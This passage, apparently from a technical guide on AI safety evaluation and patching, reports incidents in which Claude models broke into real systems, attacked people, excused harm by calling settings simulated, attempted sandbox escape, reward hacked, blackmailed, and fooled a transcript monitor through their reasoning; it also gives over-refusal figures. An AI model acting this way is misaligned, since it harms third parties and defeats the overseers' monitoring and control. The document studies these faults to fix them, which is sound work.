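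When a model suspects it is being tested, developers have less reason to discount bad results than good ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI test. In replications, the model often decided for unsound reasons that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to count misbehavior as important evidence even when the model says in its reasoning that the situation is a simulation.

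Models recognize tests less often when the inputs are realistic. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, the new models showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. Researchers can also weaken a model's internal signal of being tested and see whether its behavior changes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work from 2025 in which weakening the signal made a model respond more as it would in ordinary use.

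### When to stop

Developers can always find new slices, so they should write down a stopping rule before seeing the results. The health assistant's developers might stop adding data once all of these conditions hold on a final test set that nobody has used for tuning. The thresholds are examples.

1. **Harm.** Every slice gets through 300 independent harmful requests without a failure. Slices where one failure could cause serious injury or expose someone's records get through 3,000.
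2. **Over-refusal and ability.** The model refuses no more than 5% of matched benign requests in any slice, and no ability score is more than 2 points below the compute-matched baseline.
3. **Little left to gain.** Adding data for a held-out slice lowers its failure rate by less than 1 point, averaged over enough requests and training runs to measure a difference that small.
4. **Few surprises.** In a fresh random sample of ordinary conversations, the failure rate multiplied by the Good–Turing estimate is below 1 in 10,000, and no new type of failure is severe.
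5. **The same behavior when watched.** Stating that the situation is a test changes the failure rate by less than 1 point in the slices with tools.

A model meets the third condition when adding more coverage no longer helps. If it still fails the first condition, more examples of the same kind won't fix the slice. The developers then need different answers in the training data, a different training method or a limit on what the model may do. For example, if Swahili requests that need patient records never pass, the developers can have the assistant answer Swahili questions without access to records and send requests that need them to staff.

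If the fifth condition fails, good results on the other four count for much less, and the developers should restrict the tools until they have tests that the model treats like ordinary work. They should also test again whenever they add a tool, language or group of users, because the earlier bounds apply only to the kinds of input already tested.

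## Adding data after a failure is found

Even a model that passes every test will fail in ways nobody anticipated. Developers learn of these failures from red-teamers, users or accidents, and usually respond by patching the model, which means adding training data aimed at the failure. A patch often stops the failure it targets, but it is harder to tell whether it also stops related ones. A careless patch can make the model pass the test that revealed the problem without fixing the problem itself.

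### The patching procedure

Suppose the health assistant cancels another patient's appointment to make room for a user who says their case is urgent.

1. Reproduce the failure. The developers save the whole conversation, including the system prompt and tool results, and rerun the model 200 times from just before the mistake. It cancels the appointment in 44 runs, or 22%.
2. Find the cause by changing one thing at a time. Removing the urgency lowers the rate only to 20%. Adding a note that only staff may cancel other patients' appointments lowers it to 3%. The model seems to assume it has permission unless something tells it otherwise.
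3. Decide how wide the class is. The developers check whether the model makes the same assumption in Swahili, with contact details and with prescriptions. It does, so the fault concerns permission and not appointments. They keep the prescription cases out of the training data.
4. Generate variants and matched benign requests. The variants differ in language, tool and reason, not just in wording. In the benign requests, patients cancel their own appointments, or a receptionist who has logged in cancels someone else's.
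5. Train one version with the new examples mixed into the usual fine-tuning data, and a comparison version without them.
6. Test both versions on the original failure, on new variants, on the related failures kept out of training, and on benign requests.

The table compares a patch made this way with one that contains only harmful requests about appointments:

| Test | Before | Appointments only | Full procedure |
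|---|---|---|---|
| Original failure | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| New wordings of it | 19% | 1% | 1% |
| Changing another patient's prescription (kept out) | 17% | 15% | 4% |
| Refusing legitimate cancellations | 2% | 14% | 3% |

The narrow patch looks slightly better in the first row. The third row shows that it taught the model almost nothing about permission, and the fourth shows that the model now refuses one in seven legitimate cancellations.

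Step 2 matters because failures that look alike can have different causes. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of several incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the exercise's fictional target. When Anthropic replayed that point in the exercise, the model accessed or attacked the company's systems in about 69% of runs. The rate barely changed, to about 67%, when Anthropic added evidence that the company was a long-established business. A notice that access wasn't permitted reduced it to 23%, and an explicit ban from the operator reduced it to zero.

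In another of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation. It hardly changed what it did as the signs that the systems were real became clearer, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Examples about checking for permission might fix the first failure, but fixing the second also requires examples about acting carefully when the evidence is mixed.

In July, Anthropic first said that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later concluded that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. A model's own account of a failure is a useful lead, but developers should test it before writing data based on it.

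### What patching achieved in 2024

Microsoft patched its small Phi-3 models in repeated rounds, which *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) calls a "break-fix" cycle. Each round had five stages:

1. Assemble safety data from public datasets and from new examples aimed at reported weaknesses.
2. Mix the data with general preference data, and apply supervised fine-tuning and DPO.
3. Choose the best candidate models with automated tests of safety and quality.
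4. Give them to an independent red team, which attacked them in single requests and in conversations of five or eight turns.
5. List the weaknesses for the next round.

After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful answers on average to a set of the red team's prompts. Microsoft doesn't give the number of rounds or the results of each. It also doesn't say whether any of those prompts had guided the fixes, so some of the gain may not extend to new attacks. Microsoft concluded that repeated rounds were necessary, but it didn't publish a comparison with a single round using the same amount of data.

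The finished models also refused many harmless requests. On XSTest, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of harmful requests and 26.4% of harmless ones. Phi-3-medium refused 79.0% of harmful requests and 12.4% of harmless ones, worse on both measures than an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model (81.5% and 2.4%). Later red-teaming of a Phi-3.5 model found that it resisted common jailbreaks in four languages but was still vulnerable to role-play spread over several turns.

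Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, studied how much a developer can learn from a single example of an attack. For six kinds of jailbreak, they had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each observed example, aimed at other harmful subjects. They then tried five defenses built from these imitations and ordinary user requests.

The most effective defense was a separate classifier, fine-tuned to check requests before they reach the model. With one observed example of each kind of attack, it cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, averaged over three protected models, and that of altered versions by 93.6%. Refusals of ordinary requests barely rose. Training on more imitations of each example greatly improved the defense, so a developer with only one example of an attack may still be able to produce enough data to block it.

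Peng and colleagues patched a filter rather than the model itself, so the same data might work less well for fine-tuning an assistant. They also measured refusals on everyday requests, which are easier to tell apart from attacks than benign requests matched to the attacks. The defense starts only after someone has noticed a successful attack, which may be too late for a harm that needs to happen only once.

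### Automated patching in August 2026

In the largest recent test of patching, Chen and colleagues gave each team of five AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, one alignment failure to fix in a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the model. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours and shared their results. They could not train on benchmark data or copy the behavior of a stronger model.

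The score is the share of the gap to perfect performance that a method closes. If a model scores 0.40 before training and 0.70 after it, the method has closed half of the gap of 0.60. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, combined with a geometric mean, which punishes uneven progress. For example, closing 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks gives 32%, while the ordinary average would be 55%. The best methods scored as follows:

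| Failure | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violations | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Claims a source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Agreeing with users' mistakes | 26% |

These figures are somewhat too high, because each is the best of many noisy attempts, typically 150 or more. All ten methods also improved results on benchmarks the agents never saw, which is stronger evidence, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In a separate audit, in which another model probed the trained one for up to five turns, the methods helped with almost every failure.

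The method with the highest benchmark score reduced misbehavior about as much as one from the middle of the ranking. For deception, the audit's rating of misbehavior on a scale of 1 to 10 was 7.5 without training, 5.4 with the mid-ranked method and 5.7 with the top one. For hidden instructions, the ratings were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The comparison covers only two failures, but it suggests that late gains on the benchmarks may not make a model safer.

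Many of the methods used an equivalent of matched benign requests. According to the paper for the winning deception method, a model trained to ignore pressure from users could learn to ignore all added instructions, including harmless ones about format. The agent therefore wrote pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a false statement, which the model had to correct, and the other a true statement, which it had to accept. The full set had about 2,000 to 2,600 examples.

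Changing the training method sometimes helped more than adding data. In a test on models agreeing with users' mistakes, agents limited to ordinary supervised fine-tuning closed at most 4.5% of the gap, even though they could write any examples they liked. Letting them also train the model to match a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%, and removing all limits on the method raised it to 26.4%. Each figure comes from one run on one model, but a developer whose patch fails might try another training method before writing more examples.

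#### Side effects and limits

In the main experiments, a method was rejected if it clearly lowered scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but many other abilities were not measured. When agents worked on ten kinds of failure at once in two larger models, over-refusal was the most common reason for rejection. On the 32-billion-parameter model, it accounted for 69 of 73 rejections. The best accepted method closed 22% of the gap. Without a check on refusals, the agents would have chosen a method that closed 48% but made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

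Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 patch an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had been through little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The patch used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on an audit of ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes the patch as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but the comparison favors the patch because Sonnet 5 tuned its data to this audit over more than 50 attempts, while production training has to cover much more than these ten failures.

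The agents outscored 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea but couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results. A check of 1,601 attempts found cheating in 2.4%, mostly resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance, and none of these became a reported result.

Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the fixes survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also note that the approach needs a benchmark, which a new or rare failure won't have.

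### When a patch hides the wider fault

In the same study, one team of agents developed a fix while seeing only one benchmark for hidden instructions, and closed 71% of the gap on it. On two related benchmarks, the same method closed 2% and −12% of the gap, making the model worse on one of them. It closed 69% on a fourth benchmark, so a narrow fix sometimes transfers, but the developers couldn't have known where it would.

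The same thing happened on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Three teams each worked on a different benchmark and improved their scores on it, but the average change on benchmarks they hadn't seen was close to zero.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest case in a released model. Its blackmail rate was near zero after training on honeypots, but this did not predict its behavior on inputs far from that data. There, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues report the same gap between Sonnet 4.5 and both Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on honeypots either.

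An invented example shows how much training on a test can weaken it. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a broad fault, and the blackmail test catches 90% of faulty models and never fails a sound one. A model that passes then has only a 9% chance of being faulty (0.05/0.55). Now suppose the developers train on close copies of the test, and it catches only 5% of models that still have the fault. A model that passes now has a 49% chance of being faulty (0.475/0.975), so passing is almost no evidence that the model is sound.

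Developers can avoid this by writing two tests of the same fault with different scenarios and using only one to guide the patch. They also need to keep looking for new failures. A year after the blackmail results, Lynch and colleagues reported four more kinds of misconduct in leading models: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabeling data and coaching whistleblowers.

### What Anthropic changed after the 2026 incidents

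Anthropic disclosed three break-ins on July 30, 2026, and a fourth in September. All four happened in exercises from one outside company, where the model had to find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

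The attacks on real people during AISI's own testing, which its *Incident Report* disclosed in August, were a separate case. In that test, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access.

#### Why the audits gave no warning

Anthropic found two faults behind the break-ins it studied in depth. The models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had already seen milder forms of both, but it hadn't been tracking biased reasoning closely. Its audits had also never included a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within the permitted scope, so scores on the existing tests could not have revealed this gap.

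Ordinary audits can miss even a severe fault. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments (reinforcement learning tasks with their scoring rules) that it could cheat. In simulations, the trained model attacked outside companies to steal an answer key, which it had never done before this training. But it seemed well aligned in tests that had no obvious grader to please.

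#### Which environments changed

Some of Anthropic's repairs came before the incidents, so not all of them were responses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and the September assessment give this sequence:

| Time | Change |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Undid three days of training on Mythos Preview after signs of reward hacking, and changed the environments responsible |
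| April 2026 | Stopped all changes to environments for about a month, flagged over 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks, and returned them only after repair |
| After the July disclosure | Paused higher-risk environments for several weeks and added a monitor that can stop a run; some stayed paused until a person could review them |
| Since Mythos 5's training | Added more alignment environments, and fixed or removed many tasks in which models had excused reckless acts by calling the setting simulated |

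The company told Axios that the pauses gave it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed systems in which models run. Routine monitoring, not the incident investigation, prompted most of the fixes in the last row. Many of the faulty tasks used a simulated website where the intended solution didn't work, and Mythos 5 had responded by, for example, guessing passwords or inventing data.

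In one type of added environment, Anthropic takes an ordinary task, makes it impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewards the model only for accepting that it can't finish. Anthropic had a few early versions of these environments when it trained Mythos 5, and it compared models trained with and without them. The model trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but by no more than the usual variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that model and now calls the choice a mistake.

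#### What later models scored

Anthropic built simulations of the incidents and ran them on eight models. The table shows how often each model committed a severely harmful act in a security exercise, and how often it tried to get out of its sandbox during coding work:

| Model | Severe harm | Escape attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
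| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 on both tests. On severe harm, though, they did no better than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so much of the apparent progress comes from comparing them with an unusually bad model. The rates are uncertain because the auditing model actively tried to provoke misconduct. The two newer models did severe harm only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated.

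On a separate test of biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10, Mythos 5 averaged about 4 and the two newer models averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. Anthropic wasn't measuring this fault while it trained the newer models, so it couldn't have tuned them to the test. This makes the scores better evidence of general improvement than the same scores would be after a targeted patch.

It is less clear which change caused the improvement. The best evidence comes from two versions of Mythos 5 that split from the same point partway through reinforcement learning. The average was 5.2 at that point, and it fell to 2.8 in the version with more alignment environments and to 4.1 in the version Anthropic released. This is evidence that the added environments reduce biased reasoning, but it comes from a single pair of training runs and doesn't measure harmful acts. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking explains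 most of the differences in escape attempts, but hasn't confirmed this. The company found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, which didn't become more common as reinforcement learning went on.

#### Safeguards outside the model

Anthropic also replayed the three original incidents through its safeguards, which had not been used in the exercises. The filters that guard its public models against hacking requests would have stopped all three. A second safeguard, which reviews each of a coding agent's actions before it happens, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an internal research model's.

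Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterward, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. When Anthropic hid that reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about half of the actions. A safeguard that relies on a model's explanation can therefore fail for the same reason the model does.

### Choosing a response

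The right response depends on what the first three steps of the procedure reveal:

| What the developers find | Response | Example from the health assistant | What to check afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of input causes the failure, and close relatives of it are safe | Patch narrowly | One jailbreak wording gets unsafe doses | New wordings, and harmless requests in the same style |
| The model makes the right decision in some contexts and not in others | Broaden the slice | It protects records in English but not in Swahili | Another language left out of the patch |
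| The failure appears in unrelated tasks, or the model knows the rule and argues its way around it | Change the lesson, with answers that explain the reasons | It assumes that it may do anything its tools allow | A different test of the same fault that nobody trained on |
| Training rewarded the behavior, or set tasks that the model could complete only by cheating | Fix or remove the reward | A reward for every completed booking leads it to invent a patient's consent | A version trained without the faulty reward |
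| One more failure would be intolerable, or patches keep failing | Add a safeguard outside the model | The booking system rejects changes to other patients' appointments without a staff login | Whether the safeguard holds when the model gives a convincing excuse |

When more than one row applies, the order matters. A safeguard usually comes first because developers can install it while they are still looking for the cause. Developers should remove a faulty reward before writing new examples, since further training on it could teach the behavior again.
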